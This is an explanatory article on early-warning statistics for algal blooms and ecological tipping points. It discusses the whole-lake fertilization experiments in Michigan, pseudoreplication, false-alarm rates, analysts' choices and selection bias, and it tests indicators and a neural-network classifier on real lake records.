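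There is still good reason to think the halt helped. Algae need phosphorus, and reducing its supply has ended persistent blooms in many lakes. Peter Lake's chlorophyll also fell to about the reference lake's level, which was more than a small dip from its peak. Stopping the nutrients most plausibly made a return to clear water faster or more lasting, but we cannot tell by how much from one halt in one lake.

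### Peter's earlier fertilized summer

Peter's earlier fertilized season cannot show what the lake would have done after day 180 in 2015. In the earlier season, a cyanobacterial bloom took 70 days of fertilization to develop, compared with about four weeks to reach the peak in 2015. The daily dose was the same, so weather, the food web or leftover nutrients must have made a large difference.

It is better evidence that a warning can come early. The standard deviation and autocorrelation of both pigments rose significantly more than 55 days before the bloom. If the researchers had stopped fertilizing the lake then, they would have added less than a quarter of the phosphorus it received before the bloom.

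However, a signal 55 days before a bloom on day 70 came within 15 days of the first dose. Such an early signal may be a response to the nutrients themselves, just as the water fleas' indicators, which changed a week after the first food cut, may have reflected the loss of food. Tuesday Lake's record supports this explanation. Its autocorrelation rose significantly about 14 days after fertilization began, close to when Peter Lake's signals appeared, but no cyanobacterial bloom followed.

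Carpenter and colleagues count Tuesday Lake as a correct forecast of no bloom, because the standard deviation did not rise significantly until day 80. They recommend interpreting standard deviation and autocorrelation together. This is sensible, but it matters whether an observer adopts the rule before or after seeing the season's data. A rule that acted on autocorrelation alone would have produced a false alarm and a needless halt. Fixing the limits beforehand, as the researchers did in 2015, prevents an observer from choosing a rule to fit the data.

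### What the alarm added

The lake would have responded the same way if the researchers had stopped adding nutrients on day 180 because of a fixed schedule instead of the alarm. The experiment therefore tests whether stopping on that day was early enough, but not whether the alarm gave better timing than a simpler rule would have.

Acting on a warning also makes it hard to tell whether the warning was correct. If an experimenter stops fertilizing a lake after an alarm and no lasting bloom follows, either stopping prevented a bloom or none was coming. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by randomly choosing which lakes to stop fertilizing after an alarm and which to keep fertilizing. The difference in blooms between the two groups would measure the effect of stopping, and the lakes that were still fertilized would show how often a bloom follows an alarm.

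To measure the alarm's value, researchers would need to compare it with other stopping rules, such as a fixed date or a chlorophyll reading of 15 micrograms per litre. A good rule would prevent most blooms without halting harmless fertilization. In principle, an alarm should beat a fixed date because blooms take much longer to form in some summers than in others. But in the earlier summer, when the bloom formed slowly, warning signals appeared within 15 days of the first dose, whereas the halt in 2015 came after 28 days. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 2015 rule may have required stronger evidence than a first significant rise, but they give some reason to doubt that the alarm tracked the time left before a bloom.

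### Reversing a bloom and reversing a regime shift

Peter Lake's quick recovery doesn't show whether it had come near a tipping point that would have trapped it in a polluted state. Batt and colleagues also simulated a deep lake that can become trapped. Phosphorus sinks into the sediment, and once the water is rich enough in phosphorus, the sediment releases much more of it. The clear state disappears when phosphorus inputs rise to 1.00 gram per square metre a year. To restore it, managers would have to reduce inputs below 0.52 grams, because between those levels a polluted lake stays polluted. Permanent burial removes only 0.1 per cent of the phosphorus in the sediment each year.

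Peter Lake had received extra nutrients for only four weeks that summer, so its sediment had little time to store them. A lake that has taken in farm runoff for 50 years might respond very differently if the runoff stopped.

The simulated lake could also cross a tipping point without collapsing immediately. In one run, inputs rose steadily for 200 years and passed the upper tipping point about 30 years before the end, but phosphorus in the water never jumped because the lake responded too slowly to keep up with the rising inputs. Cutting the inputs during those decades would presumably have kept the lake clear. Algae can multiply within days, so a manager who missed the start of a bloom would have much less time to act.

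### When stopping takes longer than the warning

Carpenter told PBS Wisconsin that the method could give between two and about six weeks' notice, compared with a few days for previous forecasts. *Early warning signals precede cyanobacterial blooms in multiple whole‐lake experiments* gives a wider range of 1 to 57 days across all the group's whole-lake fertilizations. Closing a beach or arranging another source of drinking water is feasible with weeks of notice but hardly with one day.

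The researchers in Michigan only had to stop adding fertilizer, whereas phosphorus already in farm soil can keep washing into a lake for years after farmers apply less. Pace said the method's success depended on "rapid reductions of nutrient inputs or treatments for algae" being possible. A treatment plant might be able to hold back its discharge for a month, but farmers could not stop the runoff from a whole valley in that time.

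Pace and his co-workers favor preventing blooms over letting a lake approach one and relying on the alarm. According to Samarrai, Pace said it would be better to reduce nutrients from the start so that blooms do not occur. The article likewise calls it safer to maintain a lake's resilience by preventing excessive nutrient inputs, which also protects the lake if the alarm fails.

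## What repeated experiments with one reference lake can show

A sensor that reads chlorophyll every five minutes produces about 26,000 readings in a 90-day summer. Such records describe Peter Lake and Paul Lake in detail, but they provide only one comparison between a treated lake and a reference lake. More readings cannot show how far the two lakes would have drifted apart that summer without treatment.

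Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, gave the name pseudoreplication to the mistake of running a statistical test for a treatment effect when the treatment has no true replicates or the replicates are not independent. In Hurlbert's example, an ecologist puts eight bags of maple leaves at one spot 1 metre deep in a lake and eight at one spot 10 metres deep. If the leaves decay faster at one spot, a test can properly show that the two spots differ, but not that depth matters, because two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. Hurlbert checked 176 experimental studies and found pseudoreplication in 27 per cent of them, and in 48 per cent of those that used statistical tests.

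In a whole-lake experiment, each lake corresponds to one spot and the sensor readings correspond to the bags. Counting successive readings as replicates is temporal pseudoreplication, one of three common errors that Hurlbert (1993) lists in *Dragging Statistical Malpractice into the Sunshine*. Schank and Koehnle, in *Pseudoreplication is a pseudoproblem*, object that the concept of pseudoreplication became a standard for judging papers and research proposals with very little critical analysis. Twenty years after his original article, Hurlbert pointed out that valid tests exist for certain experiments without replicated treatments. Such a test may support one conclusion but not another.

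### What a before-and-after comparison establishes

A before-after-control-impact (BACI) design compares a treated site with a reference site before and after the treatment. Subtracting one lake's reading from the other's cancels out the effects of weather that affects both lakes equally. The chlorophyll readings below, in micrograms per litre, are invented.

| Week | Treated lake | Reference lake | Difference |
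|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 (treatment begins) | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| 6 | 13 | 7 | 6 |
| 7 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 10 | 6 | 4 |

The average difference rises from 1 before the treatment to 5 after it, a change of 4. Randomized intervention analysis, which Carpenter and co-workers proposed in 1989, estimates how often chance alone would produce a change at least this large. The analyst shuffles the eight weekly differences, labels four of them "before" and four "after", and recalculates the change. There are 70 ways to assign these labels, and only the actual assignment gives a rise as large as 4. The p value is therefore 1 in 70, or 1.4 per cent.

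This result shows that the difference between the lakes changed around week 5, but not what caused the change. If a storm had washed nutrients into the treated lake that week, or a disease had killed the fish that usually limit its algae, the table and the p value could be the same. Hurlbert calls such accidents "nondemonic intrusion", and only adding more treated and untreated lakes can average out their effects.

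*Large-Scale Perturbations* (Carpenter 1990) describes how ozone in Los Angeles fell in a step after a new freeway diverted traffic and a new law changed the composition of gasoline. A statistical model showed that random variation was unlikely to explain the fall. But the two changes happened together, so the model could not separate their effects or rule out a third cause.

Shuffling also assumes that the weeks are interchangeable. If the difference between two lakes drifts slowly over months, neighbouring weeks resemble each other and the test detects changes too often. Running the test on untreated lakes is one way to measure this problem. LTER, the US network for long-term ecological research, described a plan to apply the test to every pair among a dozen lakes and lake basins, which would give 66 comparisons.

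BACI can also show that a warning indicator rose in the fertilized lake relative to its neighbour. But each lake gives only one observation per summer for testing whether the indicator forecasts blooms.

### Why ecologists still treat whole lakes

Carpenter agrees that researchers should replicate an experiment whenever they can, but he argues that some questions arise only at the scale of a whole ecosystem, for example when the main predators range widely. A bottle of lake water has no bass to frighten small fish towards the shore and no sediment to store phosphorus.

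Adding a second treated lake may not help much either, because lakes vary so much that an experiment with two replicates may detect only very large effects. Carpenter's *Replication and Treatment Strength in Whole-Lake Experiments* considers how many lakes it would take to detect the effect of predatory fish on algal growth. It discusses a design with five treated and five reference lakes, and a tenfold change in predators lasting at least three to five years. Carpenter suggests that the money for a second lake may be better spent on finding out how the first one works.

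A strong treatment and a long record can partly make up for the missing replicates. Pace, Carpenter and Wilkinson (2019), in *Long-term studies and reproducibility*, report that Peter Lake's average summer chlorophyll was mostly between 1.7 and 9.7 micrograms per litre in unfertilized years from 1984 to 2016. In each of the six fertilized summers before 2013, it was above 10. That difference, in such a long record, is convincing evidence that the fertilizer had an effect, even without a second lake. Predictions made in advance also help, because a coincidence is unlikely to match them. Carpenter's group had a model of the bass experiment before it began, and set the alarm limits for the 2015 halt beforehand.

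However, this defence is much stronger for blooms than for warnings. A large dose of fertilizer can produce a bloom that is obvious without statistics, but a warning signal is useful only if it appears while the change is still small. Carpenter quotes the lake ecologist David Schindler, who worried that the best-studied disturbances were "sledgehammer blows" and that it was risky to use them to predict the effects of slow, weak pressures.

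Another approach is to compare several explanations of the same data. The analyst gives each explanation a prior probability, multiplies it by the probability of the data under that explanation, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Carpenter applied this to an experiment that traced a pesticide through a pond. One model came out with a probability of 97 per cent, a second with 3 per cent, and the others with almost none. Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating alternative explanations in ecosystem experiments*, recommend such comparisons rather than testing only the hypothesis that the treatment had no effect. But the method compares only the explanations on the list, so an analyst who leaves out the storm in week 5 will attribute its effects to the fertilizer.

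### Nine fertilized summers in Peter Lake

Repeating an experiment in the same lake shows how much the result varies. Pace and colleagues compared nine summers between 1993 and 2015 in which they added nitrogen and phosphorus to Peter Lake. In seven of them, chlorophyll rose in proportion to the daily dose of phosphorus. But three summers with nearly equal doses had average chlorophyll concentrations of 20, 44 and 47 micrograms per litre. A prediction based on a single fertilized summer could therefore be off by a factor of two.

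In the other two summers, algae responded less than expected. In 2013 the researchers raised the dose week by week, but no bloom formed, and chlorophyll was only slightly higher than in a nearby unfertilized lake. In 2014 cyanobacteria formed scums on the surface, but the total amount of algae was still low for the dose. The water was unusually brown in both years. The dissolved brown matter blocks light and may also affect how much of the nutrients algae can use. In a model of the weekly data, one extra unit on the researchers' colour scale lowered chlorophyll near the surface by 55 per cent. Someone who had fertilized Peter Lake only in 2013 might have concluded that the lake hardly responds to nutrients.

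Repeated summers count as separate tests only if one year's fertilizer does not affect the next year's algae. Pace and colleagues found no sign of nutrients carrying over, since spring phosphorus averaged 13.7 micrograms per litre after fertilized years and 13.3 after unfertilized ones. They still write that the summers "were not replicates", because the doses, the weather and the food web differed.

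### Six attempts to cause a bloom

*Early warning signals precede cyanobacterial blooms in multiple whole‐lake experiments*, by Wilkinson and co-workers, applied the alarm method to six lake-years, each being one fertilized lake in one summer. The researchers tracked the standard deviation and autocorrelation of algal pigments and oxygen saturation. Blooms occurred in five of the lake-years, and in each of those, at least one indicator gave a warning before chlorophyll peaked.

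Five out of five is encouraging but imprecise. If the true success rate were only 55 per cent, five trials would still all succeed about one time in 20. "At least one indicator" is also an easy standard to meet, because applying two statistics to three measurements, as in 2015, gives six indicators. The table is based on the assumption that each indicator has some chance of giving an alarm by coincidence during a season, independently of the others.

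| Chance that one indicator alarms by coincidence | Chance that at least one of six does | Chance of this in all five bloom seasons |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 47% | 2% |
| 20% | 74% | 22% |
| 30% | 88% | 53% |

Real indicators overlap, so a coincidence in at least one of them is less likely than this. But the table shows that the value of a perfect record depends on the false-alarm rate, and the only lake-year without a bloom is too little data to estimate that rate.

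The count also depends on what qualifies as a bloom. Pace and colleagues report no bloom in Peter Lake in 2013, so that was presumably the one lake-year of the six without a bloom. The six probably also include Tuesday Lake's season of high chlorophyll without a cyanobacterial bloom. That season would then be counted among the five blooms, although Carpenter's group had earlier scored it as a correct forecast of no bloom.

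The results also depended on the details of the analysis. Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues (2017) gave a conference talk, *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes*, a year before publication. They reported a warning in all but one instance, with lead times of 1 to 61 days. The published range is 1 to 57 days. With only five blooms, changing the result for one raises the success rate from 80 to 100 per cent.

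The talk also reported that more indicators gave warnings before larger blooms. If this holds up, a manager could use the number of alarms to judge how severe a bloom will be. But a bloom's own growth may set off the alarms, and larger blooms may set off more of them because they grow faster. Comparing the number of alarms with the amount of chlorophyll on the same day would help test this.

### How much should an alarm change a forecast?

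To judge an alarm, an observer needs to know how often it sounds when no bloom is coming. Buelo, Pace and colleagues (2022) fertilized a lake again and combined the results with records from earlier years, with and without added nutrients. In *Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics of algal blooms*, they compared the alarm rate when a lake was being pushed towards a bloom with the rate when it was not.

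For the rolling-window standard deviation, the alarm rate was 2.5 to 8.3 times as high in lakes on the way to a bloom, depending on the measurement. This ratio can update a prior estimate of the chance of a bloom:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × (true-alarm rate / false-alarm rate)

A 10 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 9. A ratio of 2.5 raises the odds to 2.5 to 9, a chance of 2.5/11.5, or 22 per cent. A ratio of 8.3 raises them to 8.3 to 9, a chance of 8.3/17.3, or 48 per cent.

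| Chance of a bloom before the alarm | After an alarm with ratio 2.5 | After an alarm with ratio 8.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 14% |
| 10% | 22% | 48% |
| 30% | 52% | 78% |

The same alarm therefore justifies different actions in different lakes. It might justify taking extra water samples where blooms are rare, and arranging another supply of drinking water where blooms are common in warm summers.

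A manager learns less from the absence of an alarm than from an alarm, and can't tell how much less from the ratio alone. Suppose the alarm sounds in 25 per cent of periods before a bloom and 10 per cent of other periods, a ratio of 2.5. If the chance of a bloom was 10 per cent, silence lowers it only to 8.5 per cent. If the two rates were 50 and 20 per cent, the ratio would be the same, but silence would lower the chance to 6.5 per cent.

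Alarms in several measurements also provide less evidence than the same number of independent alarms, because algae affect chlorophyll, oxygen and pH together and a second alarm often repeats the first. With a likelihood ratio of 2.5, one alarm would raise a 10 per cent chance to 22 per cent, and two independent alarms would raise it to 41 per cent. The chance after two related alarms probably lies between those figures.

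The ratios are uncertain because the days in each record are not independent. A rolling window can keep an alarm going for weeks, so a false-alarm rate calculated from hundreds of days may depend on only a few episodes. If there were four false alarms, a fifth of the same length would lower the ratio from 5 to 4. The figure of 8.3 is also the best result from several measurements, and a result chosen that way is usually worse on new data.

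A more basic problem is that the alarm may respond to the fertilizer rather than to an approaching bloom. Buelo and colleagues' published analysis code, *TvS AlgalBloom EWS*, shows that their trend tests treated every day from the first dose until the start of the bloom as part of the approach. If they calculated the alarm rates the same way, such an alarm would count as a success. Like the water-flea experiment, the lake experiments lacked a comparison group under mild stress. Lakes that receive some nutrients, but too little for a bloom, would show whether the standard deviation indicates an approaching bloom or only a change in the water's chemistry.

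### Why autocorrelation did no better than its false alarms

Autocorrelation gave far fewer alarms than standard deviation. Its alarm rate was no higher before a bloom than at other times for any measurement, so an autocorrelation alarm should not raise a 10 per cent estimate of the chance of a bloom.

This matters for the theory because autocorrelation measures slow recovery more directly than the standard deviation does. If random shocks stay the same size, autocorrelation has to rise from, for example, 0.5 to 0.9 to double the standard deviation. The standard deviation can also double with no change in recovery, because there are twice as many algae or because the weather delivers larger shocks. These other causes become more plausible when only the standard deviation gives a useful alarm. A manager may not care about the cause, but the result is weak evidence for critical slowing down.

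The test could also easily have missed a moderate rise in autocorrelation, because the analysis code compares the reference lake with an alarm state in which the true autocorrelation is 0.95. The software's *quickest detection* function uses a 21-day window by default, and 21 readings from a system with a true autocorrelation of 0.95 give an average estimate of only about 0.75. Recovery may therefore have slowed down even though this alarm did not work in these lakes.

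### Two sets of maps that disagree

Researchers can map a lake in one outing with a boat carrying sensors, then look for spatial warnings. In *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues (2017) mapped Peter Lake this way while adding nutrients. Before the bloom, spatial variance, spatial autocorrelation and a new index based on extreme values all changed as theory predicts. None changed noticeably in the reference lake.

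Buelo and colleagues later mapped Peter Lake in much the same way and found that the spatial standard deviation and Moran's I, a measure of spatial correlation, gave little or no warning of a bloom. The standard deviation through time did give advance warning of the same bloom in most measurements. Robinson and Donovan (2025), in *Assessing and comparing early warning signal performance in spatially-structured systems*, note that signals using spatial information should in principle outperform those that average over space, so one might have expected the opposite result.

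The most likely explanation is that each map captures only one day. Buelo, Pace and colleagues report in a conference summary (*Evaluating Temporal and Spatial Early Warning Statistics of Algal Blooms*) that the spatial statistics varied greatly between sampling dates and overlapped heavily between the two lakes. Butitta and colleagues had warned that water mixing could hide biological patterns. Wind can push floating cyanobacteria to one shore, which temporarily raises the spatial variance whether or not the lake is near a bloom. This movement also makes recovery length hard to use in open water, because no bad patch stays in place.

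As a rough example, suppose that wind alone makes a lake's spatial standard deviation vary by 50 per cent from one map to the next. With five maps of each lake, the difference between the lakes' averages would have an error of about 32 per cent, so an increase of less than about 60 per cent would be hard to detect. A fixed sensor also records the effects of wind, but a few weeks of readings cover many windy and calm days.

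The two experiments may also have differed in how patchy their blooms were, or the result from one set of maps may have been luck. With only one bloom in each experiment, we can't tell which result is typical. Results from other lakes suggest that the choice of measurement matters too. *Evaluation of temporal and spatial indicators of regime shifts in shallow lakes* tested similar indicators in nutrient-rich lakes that had not been experimentally fertilized. The spatial standard deviations of oxygen and pH failed to indicate a second bloom in one lake, because algae were not the only source of the lake's production.

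### Repeats in the same few lakes

The repeated experiments in Peter Lake took place in the same basin, with the same sediment and surroundings, and the same research group analysed them. The experiments in Peter and Tuesday lakes also share a reference lake, Paul Lake. If Paul has an unusually calm summer, alarms based on the difference between each experimental lake and Paul may be triggered in both lakes for the same reason.

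By a standard formula, n tests whose outcomes have a correlation of r with one another carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent tests. Nobody knows the real correlation between lake-years, but even a modest one of 0.3 would make six of them equivalent to only about 2.4 independent tests.

In 1990, Carpenter argued that ecologists would learn more by repeating key experiments than by adding replicates to the original ones. He said the best repetitions would use another region, another team and perhaps other methods. The fertilization experiments in Michigan tested the warnings in different summers and at different doses, but not in another region or with another team.

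*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (2023) examined plankton in lakes around the world and found few critical transitions. Most indicators predicted abrupt changes no better than chance, and combining several variables helped only slightly. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers processed each record before calculating the indicators. No experimenter applied a known driver to these lakes, so the poor results don't contradict the Michigan experiments. They do suggest that managers of other lakes should expect alarms to be less reliable than the ratios from Peter Lake imply.

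## How analysts' choices change the result

An analyst has to make at least seven choices to turn a raw lake record into a reported warning. *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) describes most of them step by step, and several later studies used its accompanying software.

| Choice | Typical options | How it can mislead |
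|---|---|---|
| Variable | Chlorophyll, oxygen, pH, zooplankton | Some variables may not slow down at all |
| Detrending | None, a straight line, a moving average | A leftover trend resembles slow recovery |
| Window length | A quarter to three quarters of the record | Short windows give noisy estimates, long ones blur changes |
| Indicator | Variance, autocorrelation, skewness, slow swings | They often disagree |
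| Trend test | Kendall's τ with or without simulated comparisons | Ordinary p values are far too small |
| End date | The last reading before the shift, or an earlier one | Early readings from the shift itself inflate the indicators |
| Alarm threshold | One or two standard deviations | A low threshold catches more collapses but raises more false alarms |

Four variables, three bandwidths (how many neighbouring readings the moving average covers), three window lengths and four indicators give 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 144 analyses of one lake, even with the last three choices in the table fixed. If each analysis has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, about seven of the 144 will show a significant rise in a stable lake. The analyses overlap, so their false alarms tend to occur together. But even if all 144 were equivalent to only ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm would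 be 40 per cent.

An honest analyst who runs only one of the 144 analyses can still have this problem. Suppose they plot the chlorophyll record, notice a slow wave in the middle and choose a wide bandwidth to preserve it. The choice is reasonable, but a different record would have led them to a different bandwidth. A p value is valid only if the analyst would have done the same analysis whatever the data looked like, so here it overstates the evidence. Statisticians call this the problem of forking paths, because the analyst's choice at each fork depends on the data, even if nobody tries the other paths.

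### Trends that look like slow recovery

Analysts usually subtract a smooth curve from the record and compute the indicator from what remains. If the curve fits poorly, the trend left in the data raises the autocorrelation. The growth of a bloom can also raise it.

In a record with no memory, each reading is an independent random value. If a linear rise of r standard deviations remains across the window, it adds r²/12 times the variance of those random values.

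| Leftover rise across the window | Apparent autocorrelation | Apparent standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| 1 standard deviation | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.57 | 1.53 |

If chlorophyll rises at an accelerating rate, a straight line fits it worst towards the end of the record. Subtracting that line leaves the most trend in the last windows, so variance and autocorrelation both rise as they would under critical slowing down, even though the lake is not recovering more slowly from disturbances.

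A curve that follows the data too closely causes the opposite error, because it removes the slow swings that the indicators are supposed to detect. Dakos and colleagues tested this on a simulated harvested population with 970 readings before a known fold. They varied the bandwidth from 5 to almost 200 readings and the window from 25 to 75 per cent of the record. Autocorrelation rose strongly at every setting, but the standard deviation fell at some of the smallest bandwidths, which would have suggested that a population close to collapse was becoming steadier.

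Dakos and colleagues recommend repeating an analysis over many settings in this way. They say the resulting maps can help an analyst find the settings with the strongest trend, but that the choice should depend on the characteristics of the record. Basing the choice on the record is much safer, because picking the settings that maximize the trend would produce strong trends in stable lakes too.

### Overlapping windows

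Even with perfect detrending, a short window gives a poor estimate of autocorrelation. The standard error is approximately

√((1 − a²)/n)

where a is the true autocorrelation and n is the number of readings. With 28 daily values and a true autocorrelation of 0.5, this is about 0.16, so estimates between 0.2 and 0.8 would be unremarkable.

Successive windows overlap, so errors in the indicator persist for weeks. This makes the indicator drift in long, smooth swings, which can easily produce a large Kendall's τ even when there is no underlying trend.

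Suppose an analyst takes 100 independent readings from a stable lake and calculates the variance in a moving window of 50 readings, which gives 51 values. The usual formula for Kendall's τ treats these values as independent, so it implies that chance would move τ by only about 0.10 and that anything above 0.19 is significant. But consecutive windows share 49 of their 50 readings, so the variance changes in small random steps. For a random walk like this, chance moves τ by about 0.49. Roughly a third of stable lakes would therefore appear to show a significant rise in variance, instead of the 2.5 per cent expected if the values were independent.

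The usual remedy is to compare the record with surrogates, artificial records that share its general character but have no approaching transition. Dakos and colleagues fit a simple model with constant properties to the detrended record, use it to generate 1,000 records of the same length, and put each through the same rolling-window analysis. If 30 of the 1,000 surrogates have a τ at least as high as the real record's, the p value is 0.03. The surrogates are also analysed with overlapping windows, so the comparison allows for the drift that the overlap causes.

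Surrogates correct only for the steps that the analyst also applies to them. An analyst who tried 144 analyses and reported the best should run all 144 on each surrogate, then compare the real record's best τ with the surrogates' best. A low p value also doesn't show that recovery slowed down. If a lake receives larger shocks late in the summer, its standard deviation will rise, but the standard deviation of its surrogates, which have shocks of constant size, usually won't.

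### Gaps, outliers and short records

Liu, Morr and colleagues (2025) show in *The influence of data gaps and outliers on resilience indicators* that the agreement between variance and autocorrelation, which analysts often find reassuring, can be close to automatic. A common way of estimating the recovery rate from variance rearranges the formula V = s²/(1 − a²), where V is the variance, s is the size of the random shocks and a is the autocorrelation between successive readings. The analyst estimates s from what remains after predicting each reading from the previous one, and that prediction already uses the autocorrelation. In a complete record, whether the recovery rates estimated from variance and autocorrelation agree therefore depends mainly on how far the first reading lies from the average, which has nothing to do with slowing down.

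Missing readings weaken the relationship between variance and autocorrelation. One missing reading removes one value from the variance calculation but two pairs of neighbouring values from the autocorrelation calculation, so the two estimates come from slightly different data. In simulated records of 1,000 readings, removing 1 per cent noticeably disturbed the relationship. Satellite records of evergreen broadleaf forest, where clouds often block the view, had 66 per cent of their values missing, compared with 1.6 per cent for closed shrubland. The two measures agreed more closely for some types of vegetation than for others, and Liu and colleagues could largely reproduce these differences by giving simulated records the same proportions of missing data.

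Filling gaps in a record can distort the result more than leaving them. If daily values are independent but every second one is missing, drawing straight lines between the remaining points raises the autocorrelation from 0 to 0.67. If gaps are filled this way, a sensor that fails more often late in the season could produce a rise in autocorrelation that looks like a real warning.

Isolated outliers lower autocorrelation, since they add variance without making neighbouring readings more alike. Outliers that double the variance cut an autocorrelation of 0.8 to about 0.4. Liu and colleagues found that when analysts rely on autocorrelation, outliers make a system look more resilient than it is, so the warning may come late. They worked with simulations and satellite images of vegetation, but outliers from a fouled lake sensor would presumably have a similar effect.

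A longer record helps only if it contains more recoveries. Van der Bolt and colleagues found fewer significant trends in slow systems, though every system had 2,500 readings before its transition. In their test of driver speed, the fastest-changing driver left at most 500 readings before the shift, and field ecologists rarely have even that many.

van der Bolt and colleagues also had to decide where each record ended. A slow system slides into its new state so gradually that the start of the shift is hard to see, and including part of the slide raises both indicators. They could set a cut-off because they knew the equations. Someone analysing a real lake has to judge by eye or by a statistical test, usually after learning that the lake has shifted.

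### Studying only the systems that collapsed

The choice of which lakes to analyse can mislead as much as any analysis setting. Boettiger and Hastings compare it to a 1968 Californian criminal case, *People v. Collins*. A mathematics instructor had testified that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. The state's supreme court reversed the conviction because several people among millions might match, so a small chance that an innocent person matches does not mean a small chance that a matching person is innocent. Confusing these two probabilities is called the prosecutor's fallacy.

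Studies that examine only past collapses can overstate how well rising variance predicts collapse. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 stable populations collapse by chance, and variance rises before seven of those collapses. Rising variance appears to have a success rate of 70 per cent if analysts count only the collapses. But if variance also rises in 200 of the 990 survivors, only 7 of the 207 populations with rising variance collapse, or about 3 per cent.

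In Boettiger and Hastings's simulations of chance collapses, a population died out if it fell below a critical size. For each of the 266 populations that collapsed, they cut the record off while numbers were still above that size and measured the trends in variance and autocorrelation with Kendall's τ. Many of these populations had significantly higher τ than identical populations that survived.

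Selecting records because they end in collapse biases tests towards finding warning signals, even when the collapse happened by chance. A population far from its usual size tends to return strongly towards it, so a chance collapse requires an unbroken run of bad luck that drives the population down quickly. Such a run makes successive counts more alike and widens their spread, just as slow recovery would. An analyst could avoid the bias by ending each record before the run began, but finding that point requires knowing the population's equilibrium. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) extends the argument to any unusually large excursion, even one from which the system returns, so choosing a lake for study because it had one dramatic summer is enough to cause the bias.

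Boettiger and Hastings also fitted their model of a steady approach to a fold. This more specific analysis was less prone to false alarms and found no such approach in any of the 266 populations, though they caution that false alarms are still possible.

Replicated experiments are useful because researchers have every system they started with, including those that survived. This benefit is lost if the analysis leaves some systems out. For example, of the 26 starved *Didinium* populations that died, Clements and Ozgul analysed only the 16 with a detectable tipping point.

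### Lakes that nobody manipulated

Two studies applied the indicators to long monitoring records, using more systematic rules than most earlier work. Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues (*Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems*, 2016) studied five lakes in Germany, the Netherlands, Estonia and the United States. Each had undergone a sudden, lasting change that ecologists understood fairly well. They picked 14 variables that should have been involved in the changes and computed four indicators for each of the 16 resulting records leading up to a shift. To keep the window length from deciding the result, they tried every length in steps of a year and used the median trend.

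Autocorrelation and the strength of slow fluctuations each changed in the expected direction in 10 of the 16 records, standard deviation in 9 and skewness in 7. In total, 36 of the 64 results (56 per cent) were in the expected direction, compared with an average of 32 expected by chance.

Gsell and colleagues also report that at least one indicator gave a warning in 14 of the 16 records. As in the whole-lake bloom experiments, this standard is easy to meet by chance: four coin tosses produce at least one head 15 times out of 16 on average. All four indicators gave a warning in one record and none did in two, close to the one record each that coin tosses would produce on average. This comparison is only rough because the indicators overlap and so, unlike coin tosses, are not independent. When tested against surrogate data, only three of the 64 trends were significant at more than half of the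 window lengths.

The researchers had readings only every two weeks or every month, but algae reproduce within days, so most of a recovery could happen between two samples. Autocorrelation was often low and sometimes negative. The study is better evidence about what ordinary monitoring can detect than about whether recovery slowed. Gsell and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no comparable lakes without a shift, so they could not measure false alarms directly.

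The second study, *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, by O'Brien and colleagues, included such records. It covered nine lakes and treated animal and algal plankton separately, giving 18 groups. The researchers looked for an abrupt change over time, an abrupt response to the environment and two distinct clusters of states. Only four groups met these criteria for a critical transition, by which the researchers mean a jump at a fold. They ended up with 44 records that led to a transition and 242 that did not.

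O'Brien and colleagues then compared 16 combinations of ways to remove the trend and the seasonal cycle from the monthly data. The best combination differed between methods, and for each method they kept the one that predicted the most transitions correctly, to test the indicators at their best. The table gives the estimated probability that each method classified a record correctly, with 95 per cent credible intervals. An expanding window adds each new reading without dropping old ones, and multivariate indicators combine several plankton groups.

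| Method | Monthly data | Yearly data |
|---|---|---|
| Multivariate, expanding window | 59% (38–77) | 71% (47–87) |
| Single variable, expanding window | 57% (37–75) | 67% (45–84) |
| Single variable, rolling window | Close to chance | 29% (14–51) |
| EWSNet, a neural network | About 41% | About 41% |

Every interval in the table includes 50 per cent, so even the best method was not clearly better than chance. The rolling window, which most of the lake experiments used, did worst on yearly data. This is not surprising, because the median record covered 17 years, and a window half that long contains only eight or nine readings.

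The negative result from O'Brien and colleagues may partly reflect how they labelled the data. They labelled whole groups of plankton as transitioning or not, but mostly tested the indicators on single genera within those groups. A genus that played no part in the transition would not be expected to slow down, yet the lack of a warning was counted as a failure. They also call their labels a best guess, because observational data cannot reliably distinguish a fold from a steep but continuous response, so some of the indicators' apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

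### Letting a neural network choose

One response to these problems is to simulate many systems, some of which approach a tipping point, and train a neural network to distinguish those from the rest. The network can use any feature of a record, so analysts don't have to choose between variance and autocorrelation. Thomas Bury and colleagues published an early classifier of this kind in 2021.

Deb, Sidheekh and colleagues (2022) introduced EWSNet in *Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions* and reported that it reliably predicted real transitions, from rapid climate change to collapsing populations. O'Brien and colleagues tested two versions of EWSNet on data from their lakes. The versions differed only in whether the researchers had rescaled the data to run from 1 to 2.

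| Version and data | Transitions it flagged | Other records it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original scale, monthly | 92% | 80% |
| Original scale, yearly | 88% | 94% |
| Rescaled, monthly | 12% | 23% |
| Rescaled, yearly | 8% | 3% |

The network raised an alarm for almost everything when the data were on their original scale, and for almost nothing after rescaling. If a transition had a 10 per cent chance beforehand, an alarm on the original scale (first row) would raise that to about 11 per cent. The network's high detection rate would have looked excellent in a study of collapsed lakes alone, because such a study could not have measured false alarms.

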